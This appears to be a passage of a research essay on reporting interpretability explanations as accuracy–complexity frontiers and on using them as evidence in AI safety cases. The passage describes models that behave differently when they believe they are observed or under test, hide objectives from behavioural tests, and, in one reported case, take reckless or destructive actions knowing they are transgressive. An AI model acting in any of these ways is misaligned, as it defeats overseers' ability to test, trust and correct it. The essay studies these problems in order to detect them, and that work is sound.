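Readers may not be able to use a frontier even if it contains more information than a single explanation. According to the mental model theory of reasoning, summarised in *A New Look to a Classic Issue*, people reason by imagining possibilities, and they consider as few as they can because working memory is limited. Experts have limits too. The systems biologists described in *Modeling complexity* mentally simulate only limited aspects of the networks they study. If readers will think with one explanation anyway, the researchers reporting a finding are probably better placed to choose it.

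Physicists use one theory at a time but keep several. In Newtonian mechanics, an object's momentum is its mass times its speed, *mv*. In relativity, it is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At low speeds, Newton's formula is too low by a fraction of about *v*²/2*c*²:

| Object | Speed | Error in Newton's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 250 m/s | 1 part in 3 trillion |
| Earth in its orbit | 30 km/s | 1 part in 200 million |
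| Particle at half the speed of light | 150,000 km/s | 13% |

An aircraft designer can ignore relativity, but the designer of a satellite navigation system can't, because the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, and light travels about 11 kilometres in that time.

The comparison with physics supports publishing explanations of different accuracy, but an engineer can calculate the error in Newton's theory from an object's speed before deciding which theory to use. A circuit's faithfulness score of 0.80, by contrast, is an average and doesn't show which inputs the circuit fails on. To be as useful as the two theories of motion, a frontier would have to show which inputs each explanation works on.

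No published experiment seems to have compared readers who get one explanation of a network with readers who get a frontier. The closest evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which larger explanations led to slower responses and lower satisfaction. In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared the usual AI recommendation with evidence about several hypotheses. People who weighed the hypotheses made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less often, though they were slightly more likely to under-rely on it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the same general idea and found no significant improvement, and its participants engaged little with the evidence. Both papers on weighing hypotheses study AI-assisted decisions, which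 is a different task from understanding a network.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how professionals handle conflicting explanations. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use tools that rank the inputs to a prediction by importance. Almost always, 22 of them used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the tools disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The team then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

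Readers have limited attention, so publishing several explanations without guidance is risky. Accuracy and complexity figures would help them choose between points on a frontier, but not between circuits that tie on both measures. Still, people can think beyond the first possibility that comes to mind. *Reasoning about possibilities* distinguishes intuitive reasoning from slower deliberation, which can correct intuitive errors. Readers can deliberate about alternative explanations only if someone has published them. Limited attention is therefore a good reason to put one explanation first, but not to withhold the others.

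### One explanation with the frontier beside it

Researchers can lead with one explanation, explain why they chose it and publish the frontier beside it. In the invented report on circuits of 10, 50 and 200 edges, they might lead with the 200-edge circuit because it is the smallest that matches the network on at least 90% of sentences with three names. A reader in a hurry can stop there, while someone who cares only about ordinary sentences can see from the frontier that the 50-edge circuit matches the network on 88% of them.

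Researchers who report one explanation should also state which conclusions depend on the level of complexity they chose. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, recommends that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They could treat their chosen level of complexity in the same way. For example, if the early layers account for most of the effect in circuits of every size, readers can accept that conclusion however they weigh accuracy against complexity. If this is true only of the largest circuit, the researchers should say so next to the claim.

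A report that leads with one explanation also needs to say whether others did equally well. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that checks claims about minimal circuits against a list of criteria. In a demonstration, a toy explanation of indirect object identification met most of the criteria, but it included no check on whether other random seeds, or other ways of breaking ties during pruning, would have produced a different circuit. The reported circuit could therefore have been one of several equally plausible ones.

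When a program has ranked every edge, adding the other points on the frontier takes little work. When people have worked out an explanation by hand, a full frontier is often unrealistic, and they may have to settle for two or three versions at different levels of detail. Wang and colleagues came close to this in 2022 with their naïve and 26-head circuits.

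## What would change in safety cases

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI companies have begun to adopt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning on their most capable models, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A developer who wants to use an explanation of a network as evidence in a safety case has to decide how accurate the explanation must be.

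### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Many safety cases use a notation called Claims–Arguments–Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

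*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching evidence directly to the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument in between. Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake, for example by reporting that a circuit reproduces 97% of a model's refusals without explaining why this makes the model safer to deploy.

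A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. For example, testers may have prompted the system badly and so underestimated what it can do. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. They prioritize defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

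They also calculated how certain each part of a case must be. They took a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and combined the confidence *c* in each component in two ways:

product: overall confidence = *c*⁷

sum of doubts: overall confidence = 1 − 7(1 − *c*)

Under either formula, overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. Under the product formula, if one component is an interpretability claim that warrants only 90% confidence, confidence in the whole fragment can't exceed 90%, however strong the other six components are.

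Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time. Circuits on the same frontier don't give this benefit. Researchers usually find them with the same prompts and the same ablation method, so one mistake could affect them all.

### The part interpretability plays now

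Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for safety cases, including "mechanistic" evidence, empirical tests, expert judgement and formal methods. In the safety documents that companies published in 2026, mechanistic evidence mostly supplements behavioural tests. In February, Anthropic reported that it had "experimented with" interpretability in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, with methods including activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another on a given prompt). Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

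These findings add detail to the risk assessment but don't seem to determine it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic has also used interpretability to study whether models recognise tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no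 estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: model alignment, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before employees use it outside the research environment and another before public release. Before employees get access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. A model could pass both tests without anyone knowing how it makes its decisions. Interpretability may play a larger part in the future, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the interpretability company Goodfire as one of four outside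 assessors.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of behaviour can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They cite a study of reasoning models in which probes showed the intention to refuse falling sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model gave its answer. But they don't think interpretability is mature enough to solve this problem by itself. They also describe Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more practical uses of interpretability.

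European law requires explanations in some cases but doesn't say how closely they must match the system. Annex IV of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document, among other things, the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and the methods and results of testing. Article 86 covers people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 14 says that human overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly but, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, sets no threshold for fidelity and no method of checking.

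None of these provisions requires a circuit or a frontier, but they serve readers with different needs. An authority that inspects technical documentation can work through a long explanation, while someone who has been refused a loan needs a short one. If a provider gives each of them an explanation of the same system, a frontier could show how much less accurate the shorter one is.

### One circuit as evidence

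Here is an invented fragment of a safety case for a chat assistant. The developer wants to use test results to predict whether the model will refuse dangerous requests in ordinary use. The prediction fails if the model refuses more often when it believes someone is watching, so the developer has to rule this out.

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's refusals do not depend on whether it believes it is observed |
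| Argument | A circuit reproduces the refusals, and nothing in the circuit carries information about observation |
| Evidence | A 200-edge circuit matches the model on 97% of 20,000 dangerous requests |

Each request in the test has two versions, one with signs that the conversation is part of an audit and one with signs that nobody will read it. The circuit matches the model on a request only if it makes the same decision as the model, to refuse or to comply, on each version.

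The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the table. Because the circuit carries no information about observation, it makes the same decision on both versions of a request. If the model's two decisions differ, the circuit must get at least one of them wrong. Therefore:

share of requests on which observation matters ≤ share of requests the circuit fails to match

The circuit fails to match the model's behavior on 3% of requests, so observation could affect the model's behavior on up to 3% of requests. If the model complies with 1% of dangerous requests when it believes it is observed, it could comply with up to 4% when it doesn't. A reader who saw only the claim and the circuit diagram would not know this.

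Another defeater, which no accuracy score can remove, is that the model may not have believed the signs that nobody would read the conversation. Both versions would then have tested the same belief. Researchers could try to change the model's internal representation of being observed, but this works only if they have found every place where the model stores it.

### The same claim with a frontier

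Using a frontier in a safety case is an inference from research on explanations and research on safety cases, not an established practice. In the invented example, the developer first decides that it can accept a difference on at most 1% of dangerous requests. It then searches for circuits at several sizes and lists near-ties as well as the best circuit of each size:

| Edges | Requests matched | Does information about observation reach the refusal? |
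|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | no |
| 200 | 97% | no |
| 1,000 (circuit A) | 99.3% | no |
| 1,000 (circuit B) | 99.2% | yes, through heads that read logging settings |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | yes, through the same heads |

First, the claim determines the required accuracy before the analysis begins. To support a limit of 1%, a circuit that carries no information about observation must match the model on at least 99% of requests. This rules out the 200-edge circuit, even though it might be the best choice for a researcher who wants a readable account of how refusals work. If the developer chose the threshold afterwards, it could accept 97% because its preferred circuit scored that.

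The limit should come from an assessment of how much harm the extra failures could do. Feakins and colleagues say that AI safety cases have mostly justified systems after their development, whereas safety engineers build the case throughout a system's life. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely approves what the developer has already decided. Agreeing on the limit early makes it harder to fit the safety case to a decision already made.

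The developer also has to word the claim so that evidence can support it. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a very strong claim that deserves less confidence and a weaker one that deserves more. A developer whose circuit leaves a residual cannot use this argument to establish the very strong claim that refusals never depend on observation. The developer can, however, test the weaker claim that observation changes the decision on at most 1% of dangerous requests.

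Second, the claim must hold for every explanation that reaches the required accuracy. Circuits A and B both reach it, but the model uses information about observation in only one of them. Circuit A failed to match 140 of the 20,000 requests and circuit B failed to match 160. A strict frontier would have left out circuit B, even though this difference could easily be due to chance.

The two circuits are almost equally accurate because few of the test requests mention logging settings. For requests that do, circuit A predicts that switching logging off will not affect refusals, while circuit B predicts that it will sometimes lead the model to comply. The developer therefore writes 1,000 new requests in which the model can see the settings. Switching logging off changes the decision on 40 of them, or 4%, so the claim fails in this setting. The developer would have had no particular reason to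 run this test if it had found only circuit A.

The developer can now retrain the model, hide the logging settings from it, or limit the claim to chats in which the model can't see them. Limiting the claim gives this version of the fragment:

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the model cannot see logging settings, observation changes its decision on at most 1% of dangerous requests |
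| Argument | Every explanation found that matches at least 99% of requests implies this |
| Evidence | The frontier with its near-ties, and the test with visible logging settings |
| Defeaters | The requests that circuit A fails to match may have a common cause; the searches may have missed another route; the model may not have believed the signs about observation |

Third, the safety case would list the residual among the defeaters. A report of a single circuit usually gives the 99.3% and doesn't examine the other 0.7%. For the safety case, someone has to read the 140 requests in that 0.7% and look for a pattern. Suppose 90 of them come from very long conversations, which make up only a tenth of the test. The mismatch rate for long conversations would then be 4.5% (90 out of 2,000), far above the limit, and the developer would have to explain them separately or exclude them from the claim.

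Fourth, the developer discloses how hard it searched. Suppose it ran the search 20 times with different random seeds, and three runs led to circuit B. If each run has a 15% chance of finding that circuit, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is 0.85ⁿ:

| Number of runs | Chance of missing circuit B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 20 | 4% |

A developer that ran the search once would therefore probably have reported circuit A in good faith. Even 20 runs give almost no assurance about a circuit that turns up in one run in 1,000, since they would miss it 98% of the time.

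### Behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 inputs

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in 10,000, and an explanation matches the model on 99% of inputs. Over a million inputs, the explanation is wrong 10,000 times, and the dangerous behaviour occurs 100 times. The explanation could miss all 100 cases and still be 99% accurate. Getting those 100 right would raise its accuracy only to 99.01%. Even an explanation that is 99.99% accurate could miss all 100.

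Moving along the frontier is therefore a poor way to find rare behaviour. A larger circuit may gain accuracy on common cases and still miss the dangerous ones. The test may also contain no dangerous cases. If they make up one in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none, and the 20,000 requests in the invented test would have a 14% chance. The developer would need about 30,000 to reduce the chance to 5%. At the same rate, a model that handles 10 million requests a day would behave dangerously about 1,000 times a day.

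These figures assume the dangerous inputs turn up at random. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that the test never includes, such as a particular date or an unusual combination of tools, a larger sample of the same kind won't reveal it.

Whether a rare failure is acceptable depends on the damage it can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions cannot cause great harm, from high-stakes ones, where a single decision can. A setting is low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with the total value at stake, where *ρ* is the largest loss one decision can cause and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it. If the worst decision costs $100 and the system makes 1,000 decisions between rounds of training, it can lose at most $100,000, which a large company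 might accept. An average error rate is useful evidence in this setting, but it is little help in assessing an agent that could leak dangerous information in one step.

Other kinds of evidence address rare cases more directly:

| Evidence | How it helps with rare cases | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bounds | cover every input in a stated domain | informative only for very small networks so far |
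| Estimates calculated from the weights | do not need a sample that contains the failure | demonstrated mainly on networks with random weights |
| Deliberate attempts to make the model fail | concentrate on inputs likely to cause trouble | finding no failure does not show that none exists |
| Probes that check every response | can catch a rare case when it happens | false alarms, and kinds of failure the probe was not trained on |
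| Isolated computing environments | limit the damage whatever the cause | do not show that the model itself is safe |

False alarms can be a serious problem even for an accurate probe. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A developer could still use the probe to choose which responses to examine further, but shutting the model down at every alarm would make it unusable.

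A frontier can help with rare behaviour indirectly. When two near-tied explanations make different predictions for some unusual kind of input, as circuits A and B did for logging settings, researchers know where to test next. This works only if at least one explanation includes the mechanism that produces the rare behaviour.

### How outsiders could check a frontier

Evidence in a safety case has to withstand challenges from other researchers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing findings after publication and would post replications, failed attempts and partial results. They would turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could revise. Other tools would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people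 who follow it.

In the invented example, the safety case would link its claim to the list of circuits that reach 99%. If an outside researcher later found circuit B, the link would show which claim to recheck. A claim would then stay open to challenge for as long as the model was in use, which fits Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case should cover a system's whole life.

The proposal cites an earlier success in biology, a 2001 standard for the minimum information that researchers should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The standard was meant to let others interpret and reproduce the results. Interpretability researchers could agree on a similar minimum for explanations used in safety cases, including the near-ties and the number of searches. That minimum could also include Mahale's rule, which checks whether a statement still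 holds when the analysis settings change.

Outside researchers also need access to a model's activations, and often its weights, to compute a circuit frontier. Usually they can only question the model and read documents about it. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven laws and policy frameworks in detail and found that none consistently matched the evidence it called for to the access independent evaluators have. They propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary access that some companies already give evaluators before release: linear probes, activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), and comparisons of the model before and after training.

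Each of these could be reported as a frontier. For example, evaluators could compute one frontier before safety training and another afterwards. If a route from observation to refusal appeared only in the second, the training probably caused it.

### Objections

Regulators and executives need more than a table of explanations to decide whether a company may release a model. In a safety case, the required accuracy reduces the frontier to a yes-or-no question of whether every qualifying explanation supports the claim. Decision-makers could read the answer first, along with the main defeaters, and ask technical staff to examine the rest. Barrett and colleagues recommend using visual displays to explain confidence to executives, who may have little technical background, and a frontier is easy to plot.

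Developers could also pick whichever point on the frontier suits them. Publishing the frontier and fixing the required accuracy in advance removes much of this freedom, but a developer could still choose an easy set of prompts or a lenient ablation method.

Requiring the claim to hold for every explanation also gives developers a reason to search less, because a developer that searches less is less likely to find an explanation that contradicts its claim. In the invented example, a developer that stopped after one run would probably have passed. Disclosing the search effort lets readers notice this, but Seth and Sankarapu describe commercial and political pressures that favour quick tests over deeper checks, so voluntary disclosure may not be enough. A regulator could also set a minimum number of searches and have an outside team run some of them.

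A long table can also create false confidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that a study can seem rigorous just because it passes a checklist, and recommends treating guidelines as one part of a wider judgement. The same caution applies to a frontier, because five circuits that all support a claim are weak evidence if they were tested on the same narrow set of prompts.

The hardest objection to answer is that computing frontiers may take too many resources. Repeated circuit searches already take a lot of resources on small models, and the largest models are far bigger. The auditing proposal lists the resources needed for exhaustive testing on the most capable models as an unsolved problem. Developers could save effort by computing frontiers only for the claims on which the whole case depends, and by using Barrett and colleagues' ranking to decide which defeaters to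 investigate first. If even that takes too many resources, they should present the single circuit as supporting evidence and base the safety case on monitoring and containment.
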